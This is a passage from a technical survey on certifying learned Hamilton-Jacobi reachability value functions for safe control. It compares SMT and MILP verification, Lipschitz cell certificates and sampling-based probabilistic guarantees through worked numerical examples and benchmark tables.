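Computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. According to *Incremental stability in $p=1$ and $p=\infty$* (2026), approximating it to arbitrary accuracy is also NP-hard. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) describes a tighter upper bound from semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization over matrices. This method bounds $M_1$, but the residual also requires $M_2$.

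Even an exact $L_r$ would be large for the Dubins car. If the network smooths the crease over 0.01 radians, the residual falls from zero to −0.47 and returns to zero within that width, so $L_r$ is at least about 95 (author's own arithmetic).

### Searching for a proof automatically

Solanki and colleagues avoid global Lipschitz constants. They write the network, its derivatives and the Hamiltonian as one long formula and give it to dReal, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. The solver looks for a state and time at which the terminal error exceeds $\eta_1$ or the residual exceeds $\eta_2$. Solvers of this type divide the domain into boxes, compute a range for the formula over each box, and discard the box if no violation is possible there. Discarding every box proves the bound.

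No algorithm can decide all such questions exactly, so dReal allows a small numerical tolerance. It may therefore report a violation that doesn't exist, but when it reports no violation, that result is a proof.

When the solver finds a violation, CARe retrains the network, drawing 10% of the new samples from near the violation, and tries again. After each successful proof, it lowers the target by 10%. The published example is a double integrator, an object on a line whose acceleration is the control. Its state consists of its position and velocity, and the task is to find the states it can reach within one second from an initial disc. The network has a single hidden layer of 16 sine units. The first column gives $\eta = \eta_1 + \eta_2$, 95% of which is allotted to the residual.

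| $\eta$ | Training before the attempt | Solver time | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 837 s | 1,367 s | certified |
| 0.27 | none | 22 s | counterexample |
| 0.27 | 181 s | 2,735 s | certified |
| 0.243 | none | 5,537 s | certified |
| 0.2187 | none | 237 s | counterexample |

After the last counterexample, more training could not bring even the sampled loss below 0.2187, so 0.243 is the final result. The solver ran for 2 hours and 45 minutes in total, compared with 17 minutes of reported training (author's own arithmetic). It found counterexamples quickly, but for each proof it had to rule them out over the entire domain.

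The certified error bound, 0.243, is large for this problem. The function that defines the initial disc, $x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 0.5$, has a minimum of −0.5, so the bound is almost half the function's depth. Shifting the level that defines the disc's boundary by 0.243 would change the disc's area by 49% in either direction. A figure caption in the paper gives the disc's radius as 0.25, which doesn't match the formula. If the caption is right, the depth is only 0.0625, and the bound is nearly four times that (author's own arithmetic).

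The network's accuracy was the obstacle at 0.2187, and a larger network would probably fit better. But Solanki and colleagues say that dReal limits the network's size in practice, because every added unit makes the formula more complex. DeepReach's network has 96 times as many sine units as this one, nested in three layers of 512. The CARe software also includes a pursuit example, but the paper reports results only for the double integrator.

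### A faster verifier on a smoother problem

Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, certified much smaller errors for a related equation. The task is to balance an inverted pendulum, again with two state variables, at the lowest total cost over infinite time. A fixed residual bound such as $\eta_2$ does not work there because errors can accumulate forever, and Liu constructs a residual that is arbitrarily small everywhere but still adds up to an infinite error. The theorem therefore bounds the residual relative to the running cost. If the residual is at most a fraction $\eta$ of the running cost at every state, the learned value is within the same fraction $\eta$ of the true value.

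Near the balanced position, the running cost and the residual both approach zero, so a verifier can't reliably compare them. Within a radius of 0.1 of that position, Liu instead bounds the residual's second derivatives, which limits how fast the residual can grow with distance. Outside that radius, the verifier checks the inequality directly.

For a network with 400 hidden units, this gave $\eta = 2.2\times10^{-4}$ in 132 seconds on an H100, a data-centre GPU. The resulting controller's cost is at most 0.044% above the optimum (author's own arithmetic). The verifier, α,β-CROWN, propagates bounds through the network's layers and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose.

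Liu certified 25 times as many units as CARe in a fraction of the time. The equation probably explains some of the difference. It has no time variable and no minimum with zero, and its best control varies smoothly with the slopes of the value function, which avoids the abrupt switch that causes problems for the Dubins car. Going from 100 to 800 hidden units raised the time from 27 to 654 seconds, and Liu says certification remains challenging in higher dimensions.

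### Verifying the set instead of the equation

A learned set can be safe even if the learned values are inaccurate. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, drop the equation and verify two properties of the set under one fixed policy, with time advancing in steps:

- every state in the set satisfies the safety constraint;
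- from every state in the set, the policy's next step leads to another state in the set.

By induction, a trajectory that starts in the set stays in it and satisfies the constraint forever, so no error grows with the horizon. But the proof doesn't cover states outside the set, while a residual bound also proves that some states are unsafe.

The networks use ReLU units, each of which is either off or passes its input through unchanged. The search for a counterexample can therefore be written as a mixed-integer linear program, with linear constraints and one on/off variable for each unit whose state is not already known. If the program has no solution, the property holds. The value network has two layers of 32 units. The check of the second property includes this network twice, for the current state and the next one, and a model of the dynamics can add 64 units, bringing the total to 192. These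 units have up to $2^{192}$ on/off patterns (author's own count), although most never occur.

Each run of the program returns at most one counterexample, so Yang and colleagues first search for them in batches by following gradients along the set's boundary, and retrain on what they find. They run the exact solver only when this search finds none. Retraining tends to shrink the set, sometimes to nothing. To counteract this, they look for states just outside the set that satisfy the constraint and enter the set in one step, and train the network to include them. They also train the network so that neighbouring states share on/off patterns, which leaves the solver fewer cases to check.

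Their benchmark, Cersyve-9, has nine tasks, and the method produced a verified set for each on an eight-core processor. Retraining time includes failed proof attempts but not the initial training. The last column is the estimated share of the policy's truly safe states that the verified set includes.

| Task | State variables | Retraining | Final proof | Safe states kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
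| Double integrator | 2 | 29 s | 0.5 s | 94% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 31 s | 3.9 s | 96% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 175 s | 11.6 s | 91% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 185 s | 1.4 s | 75% |
| Quadrotor (planar) | 4 | 55 s | 2.9 s | 91% |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 83 s | 171.5 s | 40% |
| Point mass | 4 | 322 s | 48.2 s | 59% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 854 s | 5.5 s | 40% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 334 s | 311.9 s | 87% |

The number of variables alone does not determine the proof time. The robot arm has the most variables, but its dynamics are linear and its final proof took under six seconds. However, it needed 15 proof attempts and lost 60% of its safe states. Nonlinear dynamics generally made proofs slower, because they divide the combined network into more linear pieces.

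Yang and colleagues replaced nonlinear equations of motion with a network fitted to simulated data, and did the same for nonlinear constraints. Their proof applies to the fitted model, which they treat as the system itself in the benchmark. They leave exact verification of the original dynamics to future work. Extending the guarantee to the original equations would require a bound on the fitting error at every state and a margin in the two properties large enough to absorb that error.

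## What does each guarantee promise?

Certified balls, residual bounds and verified sets give a guarantee about every state in a region $S$, whereas sampling gives one about a share of that region. The difference is clearest for one particular state in $S$, because even a guarantee that covers 99.9% of the region doesn't establish whether that state is in the covered share.

### The two statements

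For an avoid problem with a disturbance $d$, the deterministic guarantee is

$$\forall x\in S \;\;\exists \pi \;\;\forall d(\cdot):\quad \min_{\tau\in[0,T]} l(x(\tau)) > 0 .$$

From every state in $S$, some controller $\pi$ keeps the vehicle clear of the target set whatever the disturbance does. Li, Lee and colleagues (2025) build such a set for reach-avoid problems in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, the journal version of their 2024 drone-racing preprint. They check a finite list of states and keep the ball around each one that passes. Within a ball $B$, they prove the stronger guarantee that a single sequence of controls works from every state against every disturbance ($\exists u(\cdot)\;\forall x\in B\;\forall d(\cdot)$).

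The probabilistic guarantee, for a set that the engineer fixed before sampling, is

$$\mathbb{P}_{x_1,\dots,x_N}\Big(\;\mathbb{P}_{x\in S}\big(J_{\tilde\pi}(x,0)\le 0\big)\le\varepsilon\;\Big)\;\ge\; 1-\beta .$$

The inner probability is the share of $S$, weighted by the sampling distribution, from which the induced policy fails. It does not depend on the simulations used in the test. The outer probability is taken over the random samples drawn for the test. If the whole test were repeated many times with new samples, at most a fraction $\beta$ of the repetitions would give an $\varepsilon$ below the true share.

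A tiny $\beta$ therefore gives high confidence in the bound on the violation rate, but it also loosens that bound. If 75,683 rollouts all succeed, the engineer can report $\varepsilon = 9.1\times10^{-5}$ at $\beta=10^{-3}$, but only $\varepsilon=4.9\times10^{-4}$ at $\beta = 10^{-16}$, which is about five times larger (author's own arithmetic).

Before anyone draws the samples, the chance that the test passes a set and a random start from that set then fails is at most $\varepsilon+\beta$, because either the bound is right and the start fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$, or the bound is wrong, which has probability at most $\beta$. With $\varepsilon=10^{-3}$ and $\beta=10^{-16}$, the sum is $10^{-3}$ to twelve decimal places. Lin and Bansal are right that $1-\beta$ is then so close to 1 that the difference doesn't matter in practice, but a tiny $\beta$ does not reduce $\varepsilon$.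 The two numbers are easy to confuse, and a caption in Lin and Bansal's later paper uses "confidence" for both $1-\beta$ (90%) and $1-\varepsilon$ (99.979%).

The global certificate in *From Global to Local* gives a weaker guarantee than the formula above, because its $\varepsilon$ is a share of the sampling domain rather than of the certified region. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, as in the experiments, up to 40% of a certified region that fills a quarter of the domain could be unsafe (author's own arithmetic).

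### One system, certified both ways

A system with one state variable is simple enough to compute everything exactly (the example and all its numbers are the author's own). Let

$$\dot x = x + u, \qquad |u|\le 1,$$

with a horizon of one second and starting states between 0 and 2. The target set, to be avoided, is $x\ge 2$, so $l(x) = 2-x$.

The best control is to push left at full strength, $u=-1$. Then $\dot x = x-1$, so the distance from 1 grows exponentially:

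$$x(t) = 1+(x_0-1)\,e^{t}.$$

A start below 1 moves left and is in no danger. A start above 1 moves right even under full control, and it is furthest right at the end of the second, at $1+(x_0-1)e$. This stays below 2 exactly when

$$x_0 < 1+\tfrac1e \approx 1.368 .$$

The value function is $V(x,0) = 2-x$ up to $x=1$ and $V(x,0) = 1-e(x-1)$ beyond it. It crosses zero at 1.368.

The Lipschitz certificate is based on comparing two trajectories that start at different states and receive the same control. The control cancels when one trajectory is subtracted from the other, so their separation grows by a factor of $e^t$, which is at most $e\approx2.718$ within the second. A trajectory that starts within 0.01 of a tested state therefore ends at most 0.0272 further right than the tested trajectory.

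Suppose we divide the interval from 0 to 2 into a hundred cells of half-width 0.01, with centres at 0.01, 0.03, ..., 1.99. We simulate each centre with $u=-1$ and certify the cell if the trajectory clears the target by more than 0.0272. The trajectory from 1.35 clears it by 0.0486, so every start between 1.34 and 1.36 is safe. The trajectory from the next centre, 1.37, is at 2.006 after one second, so that cell fails. The 68 cells that pass cover every start up to 1.36. The certificate misses the safe starts between 1.36 and 1.368, which make up 0.6% of the safe set, and finer cells would shrink this gap. A hundred simulations are enough in one dimension, but we can infer little from this about nine dimensions.

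The sampling method needs a learned value function. If the network had learned $V$ perfectly, no part of its safe set would be unsafe, and all the samples from it would pass. The engineer could still report only that at most a small share of the set is unsafe, because the test cannot show that the share is zero.

### The missed pocket

Suppose instead that the network is right everywhere except in an interval of width $10^{-5}$ at $x=1.8$, which it marks as safe. The induced policy still pushes left at full strength, but a trajectory starting at $x=1.8$ enters the target set after 0.22 seconds even under the best possible control.

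The learned safe set now consists of the interval up to 1.368 and the pocket. The pocket makes up $7.3\times10^{-6}$ of it, so 75,683 uniform samples all miss the pocket with probability

$$(1-7.3\times10^{-6})^{75{,}683} \approx 0.575 .$$

So more often than not, the test finds no failure and the engineer certifies the set with $\varepsilon = 10^{-3}$. The full algorithm has at least one earlier round, over the whole domain, that might also hit the pocket, which lowers the probability of missing it in every round to at most 0.39.

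The certificate is correct, because it allows 0.1% of the set to be unsafe and the pocket is 137 times smaller than that. But every start in the pocket always fails. To find a pocket this small with the confidence Lin and Bansal usually require, the engineer would need about five million samples from the set. The Lipschitz method can't miss the pocket this way, because it doesn't use the learned values. The cell next to 1.8 fails its simulation, as its neighbours do.

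Finding the pocket has its own cost. Suppose its learned value is 0.5 and one sample lands in it. The uniform correction then raises the level to $\delta=0.5$ and keeps only the states with a higher learned value, which are those below

$$1+\frac{0.5}{e}\approx 1.184 .$$

The interval loses 13% of its length. An error $0.00001$ wide removes a stretch of safe states $0.184$ wide, more than 18,000 times its size. An engineer who had planned to tolerate failures could keep the original set and report a slightly higher violation rate, but the set would still contain the error pocket.

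| Method and outcome | Certified starts | Unsafe share allowed | True unsafe share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lipschitz cells | 0 to 1.36 | none | 0 |
| Sampling, pocket missed | 0 to 1.368 and the pocket | 0.049% | 0.0007% |
| Sampling, pocket hit once, level raised | 0 to 1.184 | 0.049% | 0 |
| Sampling, pocket hit once, failure tolerated | 0 to 1.368 and the pocket | 0.054% | 0.0007% |

The third column uses the binomial condition with 75,683 samples and $\beta = 10^{-16}$, which gives rates of about half the 0.1% that Lin and Bansal's simpler formula guarantees. The three sampled sets have almost the same certificate, so a reader can't tell from the reported rates that one is completely safe and the other two contain states from which failure is certain.

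### Reading ε in operation

If a vehicle's starting states really are independent uniform draws from $S$, a guarantee at $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$, the level used in Lin and Bansal's later case studies, allows up to one expected failure in 10,000 missions. If the true rate were that high, the chance of completing 10,000 missions without a failure would be 37%. A fleet operator who wanted a 99% chance of no failures over the same number of missions would need $\varepsilon\approx10^{-6}$, and about 37 million successful rollouts to certify it (author's own arithmetic). Under a deterministic guarantee, the chance of a failure does not grow with the number of missions.

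Few vehicles start from a random state, though. A rocket that always begins its landing from the same state, with a fixed policy and no disturbance, either succeeds every time or fails every time, and the operator can't learn which from the violation rate.

More generally, starting states may come from a distribution other than the sampled one. Suppose the system in the example starts at a random position between 1.5 and 2 and is allowed to run only if the network marks its state as safe. The network correctly rejects almost every state in that range. It accepts only the states in the pocket, so every run it allows fails.

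The failure rate can rise only by a limited amount if the two distributions are not too different. If no state is more than $\rho$ times as likely in operation as it was in the test, the failure rate is at most $\rho\varepsilon$. Starts spread evenly over one tenth of $S$ have $\rho=10$, so a bound of $\varepsilon = 10^{-3}$ becomes 1%. Another bound uses the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is at most $\tau$, the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon+\tau$ (author's own derivation). Even a small shift can dominate this bound, since $\tau = 0.01$ contributes ten times as much as $\varepsilon = 10^{-3}$.

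The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) repairs guarantees this way when a simulator's trajectories differ from real ones. It assumes a bound on an *f-divergence*, one of a family of measures that includes total variation, and notes that the size of the shift can be estimated from data. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) likewise uses a robust form of conformal prediction that allows new cases to come from a different distribution than the calibration samples. Neither repair could help if all starts lay in the pocket, because $\rho$ would be about 137,000 and $\tau$ almost 1, so both of the bounds above would exceed 100%.

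The extreme case is an adversary who chooses the starting state and needs only one bad state in $S$. In the example, the adversary would pick 1.8. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-9}$ would not help unless the test also removed the last bad state. Only the deterministic guarantee covers a starting state chosen to cause a failure.

An adversary who acts *after* the start is easier to deal with, because the test can include the worst that this adversary can do. The guarantee of Muenprasitivej and Aksaray, for instance, has the form

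$$\mathbb{P}_{x\in S}\big(\,\forall d(\cdot):\ \text{the mission succeeds}\,\big)\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon,$$

again with confidence $1-\beta$.

The robot application needs more than this formula provides. The robot is supposed to have a fallback manoeuvre at every state along its planned path, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, but the theorem assumes test states drawn uniformly from the learned set. A path is a curve with no volume, so a whole stretch of it could run through unsafe states that barely count towards $\varepsilon$.

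### States visited later

A successful rollout covers the entire trajectory up to the horizon, so a vehicle that runs the induced policy from the start needs no new guarantee before then. Both guarantees end at the horizon. In the example, either method may certify a start at 1.2. After one second of full control the state is at 1.54, and after 1.61 seconds it enters the target set. Every start above 1 eventually leads to the target set, and these starts make up 27% of the one-second safe set (author's own arithmetic). Lasting safety requires a set that trajectories never leave, like the ones that Yang and colleagues verified.

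An ordinary controller often drives the vehicle, and the induced policy takes over only at the boundary of the safe set, as with the switching filters in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*. If the ordinary controller is aggressive, it can push the vehicle to that boundary repeatedly. The induced policy then starts in a thin layer of states, whereas the test sampled the whole set. If the layer made up 1% of $S$ and contained all the permitted failures, $\varepsilon=10^{-3}$ would allow 10% of the layer to be unsafe (author's own arithmetic).

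*From Global to Local* acknowledges that its violation rates apply to the sampling distributions, not to the states that the drone visits in flight. The drone also computes new local certificates as it flies, and each has its own failure probability of up to $\beta$, so the chance that at least one is wrong can grow. In a timing run of 1,423 control steps, the local procedure was active in 47%, or about 670 steps. At the stated $\beta$ of 0.001, the expected number of wrong certificates is at most 0.67. The actual risk was much smaller, because a ball whose violation rate exceeds the permitted 0.1 passes a round of 158 samples with probability below $6\times10^{-8}$ (author's own arithmetic). The risk would have been significant with a sample size that only just met $\beta=0.001$.

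The engineer can remove part of the mismatch before testing. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* states the binomial condition for any distribution over the set, so the samples need not be uniform. It also allows the rollouts to run under a complete safety filter, where the ordinary controller proposes actions and the filter can override them. If the engineer samples the starting states that the vehicle is likely to have and simulates the controller that it will use, $\varepsilon$ bounds the probability that a mission fails.

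Another weakness of uniform sampling is that the engineer chooses the region. If the range of starting states in the example began at −2 instead of 0, all the added states would be trivially safe. The certified set would be 2.5 times as long, and the same $\varepsilon=10^{-3}$ would permit an unsafe stretch of 0.0034 instead of 0.0014 (author's own arithmetic). The system would be no safer near the boundary, where the failures occur.

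### In defence of a rate

The user can tighten the limit on the missed pocket by choosing a smaller $\varepsilon$. Lowering the permitted failure rate from one in a thousand to one in a million requires a thousand times as many simulations. The number of simulations is predictable and does not depend on how complicated the network is.

In Lin and Bansal's validation runs, the sets also failed far less often than their guarantees allowed. A measured failure rate isn't itself a guarantee, but these counts can give one because each set was fixed before its validation run, so the binomial condition applies. At the same $\beta=10^{-16}$, five failures in a million give $\varepsilon = 5.2\times10^{-5}$, which is 19 times smaller than the stated $10^{-3}$. Even the 32 failures of the well-trained Dubins network give about $1.0\times10^{-4}$ (author's own arithmetic). Lin and Bansal used the runs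 only as a check and did not claim these tighter bounds.

A deterministic guarantee may also be less useful for a real machine, which can fail for reasons the model leaves out. Li and colleagues flew their drones from 50 starting states in the certified set. A few flights crashed because of weak batteries or because sunlight disturbed the motion-tracking cameras. They excluded these crashes as outliers, which is fair in a test of the certificate, since its model includes neither batteries nor cameras. With those causes removed, the drone overtook its rival from all 50 states. But an operator has to count every crash, and the only guarantee available for the whole machine is a bound on its failure rate. If the 50 successes are treated as independent random trials, they show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 5.8% (author's own arithmetic).

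## What must be true for each guarantee to hold?

Every certificate described so far applies to a mathematical model, so it can fail on a real vehicle even when the proof is correct. Suppose worn steering limits the Dubins car to turning at 1.0 radians per second instead of the model's 1.1. Its turning radius grows from 0.545 m to 0.6 m. A car pointing straight at the disc must then start at least 0.602 m from the centre to avoid it, compared with 0.579 m in the model. Head-on starts in the 2.3 cm between these distances are safe in the model, but the real car can't avoid the disc from there (author's own arithmetic). More samples or smaller balls can't reveal this error, because every simulation uses the wrong turning rate.

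### A correct model

The sampling method needs only a simulator that turns a starting state into a trajectory. The binomial argument doesn't depend on the form of the dynamics, so the simulator can be a black box that uses tables of aerodynamic data or models impacts that make the velocity jump, such as a rocket's leg touching the ground. The Lipschitz method can't handle such a jump because no finite Lipschitz constant bounds it.

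The Lipschitz method, by contrast, can account for model error, which Li and colleagues count as part of the disturbance. In the steering example, the missing 0.1 radians per second acts like a push on the heading, so a certificate that allows pushes of that size is also valid for the worn car. The engineer still needs a bound on the model error, which Li and colleagues suggest taking from earlier data or a physical model.

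A learned value function can also tolerate model error. Givens and colleagues prove that the learned tube still contains the true one if the network's residual is at least a margin $m$ on the conservative side everywhere and the model error changes the Hamiltonian by at most $m$. They tested this by making the pursuing aircraft faster and the evader slower by the same fraction $M$, while the safety filter kept using the original speeds. Networks trained with margins of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 kept their collision rates until $M$ was about as large as the margin. A network trained without a margin got worse almost as quickly as DeepReach. However, accuracy fell roughly linearly as the margin grew.

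The agreement with the theorem is only rough evidence for it, because $M$ and $m$ measure different quantities (a fraction of speed and a rate of change of the value) and the trained networks did not satisfy the theorem's condition at every state.

### Constants estimated from samples

The drift bound is valid only if $L_x$ and the other constants really are upper bounds. If the model is a black box, nobody can derive them by hand, and the obvious approach is to draw pairs of nearby states $x_i, y_i$, apply the same control to both and record the largest stretch:

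$$\hat L = \max_i \frac{\|f(x_i,u_i)-f(y_i,u_i)\|}{\|x_i-y_i\|} \;\le\; L_x .$$

The sampled Lipschitz estimate can never be too high, and it is too low whenever the samples miss the most sensitive pair. Suppose one step stretches distances by 1.02 almost everywhere, but by 1.5 in a strip that fills one ten-thousandth of the state space. There is a 37% chance that ten thousand random pairs all miss the strip. If they do, the engineer uses 1.02 and concludes that a ball of radius 0.1 grows to a radius of about 0.13 in 15 steps. If the trajectory spends three of those steps in the strip, the ball can grow to a radius of 0.43 (author's own arithmetic).

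Scenario optimization can bound the share of new pairs that stretch by more than $\hat L$, as it does for the measured drift in *From Global to Local*. But the bound must hold for every pair at every step, so a certificate built on $\hat L$ no longer covers every state in the ball. It gives only a weak statistical guarantee, because a trajectory may visit the sensitive strip far more often than random pairs do.

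Multiplying $\hat L$ by a safety factor makes a violation less likely, but no finite set of samples can prove that the factor is large enough. An engineer can prove it with a dense grid of slopes and a bound on how fast the slopes change, but that bound also has to come from somewhere other than samples.

*Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) makes the same distinction for a disturbance bound. If the engineer knows how fast the disturbance can change, the controller's safety guarantee is absolute. If conformal prediction estimates this rate from a sliding window of data, the guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and only if the data in the window are *exchangeable*, meaning equally likely in any order. A steadily building gust violates this condition because its later values tend to be larger. Standard conformal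 coverage also applies to one new value at a time, while a controller has to be safe at every step. With $\alpha=0.01$, the permitted failure probabilities over a hundred steps could add up to 100% (author's own arithmetic).

### Global or local constants

A global constant covers the whole domain, including places that the tested trajectory never goes near. Take the invented system

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.1\,(x_t^2+u_t), \qquad 0\le x\le 5 .$$

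The slope of the dynamics in $x$ is $1+0.2x$, so the global Lipschitz constant is 2, reached at $x=5$. With $u=-0.25$, a trajectory that starts at 0.5 stays there. Using the global constant, the bound on the radius of a ball around 0.5 grows from 0.1 to 3.2 in five steps.

A local constant only has to hold where the trajectories can be. At the start they are between 0.4 and 0.6, where the slope is at most 1.12, so after one step they are within 0.112 of the nominal state. Over that slightly larger interval the slope is at most 1.1224, and multiplying 0.112 by this slope bounds the radius after two steps. Repeating the calculation gives a bound of 0.181 after five steps, compared with a true worst case of 0.170 (author's own arithmetic).

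A bound using local constants is as rigorous as one using a global constant, provided that each local constant covers the whole ball at that step and not just the nominal state. Using the slope at 0.5 alone would give a radius of 0.161, which is too small. However, the local constants must be recomputed for every tested state, whereas a single global constant gives one sequence of radii for all of them.

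### Worst-case disturbances

The Lipschitz certificate covers every disturbance up to size $d_{\max}$, including one chosen by an opponent who knows the recorded controls. If a gust exceeds $d_{\max}$ even once, the proof does not cover the rest of the flight. Lin and Bansal treat systems without disturbances in both of their papers and list worst-case disturbances as future work.

The simplest way to simulate the disturbance too is to draw it at random. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) does this in a conformal test of whole trajectories, assuming that disturbances are independent across time steps and simulations. The result is valid for random disturbances of that kind, which rarely come close to the worst case. For example, a hundred independent pushes of 0.1, each equally likely to go left or right, typically add up to a net push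 of about 1, while an opponent who pushes in the same direction every time reaches 10 (author's own arithmetic).

Training a network to play the opponent gets closer but leaves a gap. Let $\hat d$ be the simulated adversary. The rollout cost against it satisfies

$$J_{\tilde\pi,\hat d}(x,0) \;\ge\; \inf_{d(\cdot)} J_{\tilde\pi,d}(x,0),$$

because the best possible adversary does at least as much damage as $\hat d$. This inequality points the wrong way. A weak controller makes $J$ too low, so the test rejects some safe states. A weak adversary makes $J$ too high, so the test accepts unsafe ones. The binomial bound is still correct about how often the policy fails against $\hat d$, but a successful rollout no longer proves that the state is safe.

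Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues (2025), in *MADR*, measured how much the choice of adversary matters. They extended DeepReach to games with an opponent by adding training labels from simulated play. For each label, a search tries out many control sequences for one player while the other follows the slopes of the current learned value function. The roles are then reversed for a second set of labels. They compared the resulting policies with DeepReach's, with those of ISAACS (which trains a controller and an adversary against each other by reinforcement learning) and with a grid solution. The game was a pursuit between two Dubins cars with six state variables, from 100 starts that the grid solution marked as narrowly safe. The capture rates were:

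| Evader | Against DeepReach's pursuer | Against its own method's pursuer | Against the grid solution's pursuer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISAACS | 20% | 32% | 60% |
| DeepReach | 45% | 45% | 71% |
| MADR | 1% | 17% | 17% |
| Grid solution | 0% | 10% | 10% |

A certificate based on tests against one pursuer can fail against another. An engineer who tested the ISAACS evader only against its own training partner would see about half the captures that a stronger pursuer achieves. DeepReach's pursuer caught the MADR evader once in 100 runs, which gives a bound of $\varepsilon=4.7\%$ at 95% confidence (author's own arithmetic), but the grid solution's pursuer caught the same evader in 17% of runs.

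Givens and colleagues also used a learned adversary, computed from a DeepReach network. In their six-variable game, the ConDR filter's collision rate was 7.8% against this adversary and 2.1% against a pursuer that always steers straight at the evader. In the three-variable game, the learned adversary did slightly worse than the simple pursuer against the DeepReach filter. DeepReach's pursuer was also the weakest against every evader in the table above, so Givens and colleagues' collision rates may be lower than a better pursuer would produce.

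Adversarial training seems to produce better policies. On a simulated quadrotor with 13 state variables and wind, Teoh and colleagues report a safe rate of 98.9% for MADR over 100,000 trajectories, against 86.6% for ISAACS. In a six-variable game, however, Givens and colleagues found that MADR marked 2.0% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 1.2% for DeepReach. They trained for 15,000 epochs with 500 states per round of labels, while Teoh and colleagues used 150,000 epochs and 20,000 labelled states. Teoh and colleagues leave formal guarantees to future work.

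Robust versions of the statistical methods do give guarantees, but so far for other problems. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) estimates where a system's trajectories will go, and surrounds each sampled trajectory with a set of perturbed versions that the estimate must take into account. Its guarantee concerns the probability that a new trajectory leaves the estimated set after such a perturbation. Ordinary conformal guarantees fail when an attacker alters the inputs. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) restores them for image classifiers by using networks with a known Lipschitz constant, which limits how far an altered image can move the score. In both cases the engineer has to specify the size of the perturbation, much as with $d_{\max}$.

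### Independent draws from a stated distribution

The binomial bound assumes that each state is sampled independently from the set. States along a simulated trajectory don't meet this assumption, because neighbouring states usually succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, where all states on a trajectory share the same outcome, 75,700 states from 757 trajectories provide only as much evidence as 757 independent samples. If all of them succeed, the correct bound at $\beta=10^{-16}$ is $\varepsilon=4.8\%$, about a hundred times the 0.05% obtained by counting every state as a sample (author's own arithmetic).

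The engineer also has to state the sampling distribution, because "uniform" depends on the choice of coordinates. Sampling speed uniformly from 0 to 10 m/s puts 10% of the samples below 1 m/s on average, while sampling kinetic energy uniformly over the corresponding range puts 1% there. Failures at low speed would then contribute a tenth as much to the violation rate. If the vehicle's actual initial states follow another distribution, weighted conformal prediction can correct for the difference when the likelihood ratios are known, as *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) notes.

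The random number generator also limits the guarantee. A generator started from a 32-bit seed can produce only about 4.3 billion different samples. The chance of drawing a misleading sample is therefore either zero or at least $2.3\times10^{-10}$, so a $\beta$ of $10^{-16}$ can't be taken literally (author's own arithmetic).

The Lipschitz method does not require a probability distribution over states. The tested states can come from a grid, a list or a guess, because each ball that passes is safe however its centre was chosen.

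### Time steps

A computer simulates a continuous system in steps, so the computed states may be inaccurate, or the vehicle may hit something between steps.

The first problem occurs in the earlier system $\dot x = x+u$ with the target set $x\ge2$, where the true boundary of the safe set is 1.368. Euler's method, the simplest simulation method, holds the velocity constant during each step. With steps of 0.1 s, it multiplies the distance from 1 by $1.1^{10}\approx2.594$ over the second, instead of $e\approx2.718$, so every start below 1.386 is safe in the simulator.

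Both methods then certify unsafe states (author's own arithmetic). If the learned boundary is at 1.386, sampling accepts every state up to it and every rollout succeeds, although 1.3% of the set actually leads to failure. With enough samples, the reported $\varepsilon$ could be a hundred times smaller than this 1.3%. With the same cells of half-width 0.01, the Lipschitz method certifies every starting state up to 1.38, and its guarantee is nominally deterministic.

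The engineer can repair the certificate by treating the simulation error as a disturbance. In each step, Euler's method is off by at most $\tfrac12\Delta t^2$ times the largest acceleration, an error of at most 0.005 here. Adding this to the drift bound means that only starts below 1.34 are certified. With steps of 0.01 s, the certificate reaches 1.36, as it did with the exact solution (author's own arithmetic). The engineer can also subtract the error bound from each sampled rollout, but this requires a bound on the simulator's acceleration, so the simulator is no longer a black box.

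For the second problem, suppose the Dubins car's position is checked every 0.1 s. The car travels 6 cm between checks, so its clearance can drop at most 3 cm below the lower of the two checked values. If the computed positions are accurate, a rollout with more than 3 cm of computed clearance at every check is also safe between checks. For a car that just grazes the 25 cm disc, the checks overstate the clearance by less than 3 mm, even if the car is turning away as sharply as it can. The full 3 cm margin is needed for a thin wall, which the car could cross between two checks (author's own arithmetic).

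*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* generates training labels using Euler steps and checks only at those steps. The resulting errors can make the network less accurate without invalidating a later test. These shortcuts matter for the certificate when the rollouts that produce it also use them.

A certificate for a discrete-time model, such as Li and colleagues', covers only the listed time steps of that model. If the real system is continuous, the certificate does not cover the states between those steps or account for differences between the model and the system. A residual bound for the induced policy also assumes that the controller can update continuously, but Teoh and colleagues' drones received commands 50 times a second, so each command stayed in force for 0.02 s.

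### Rounding errors

Single-precision arithmetic rounds each number by up to about 6 parts in 100 million. This error is usually far below the margins in a certificate, but an unstable system amplifies it like any other deviation. Over 30 steps, an initial rounding error of $6\times10^{-8}$ can grow to 0.011 if $L_x=1.5$, but stays near $10^{-7}$ if $L_x=1.02$ (author's own arithmetic).

For a sampled set, rounding matters only when the rollout cost $J$ is so close to zero that its sign could change. Counting a rollout as a success only if $J$ exceeds a small tolerance, set larger than the accumulated error, removes the problem.

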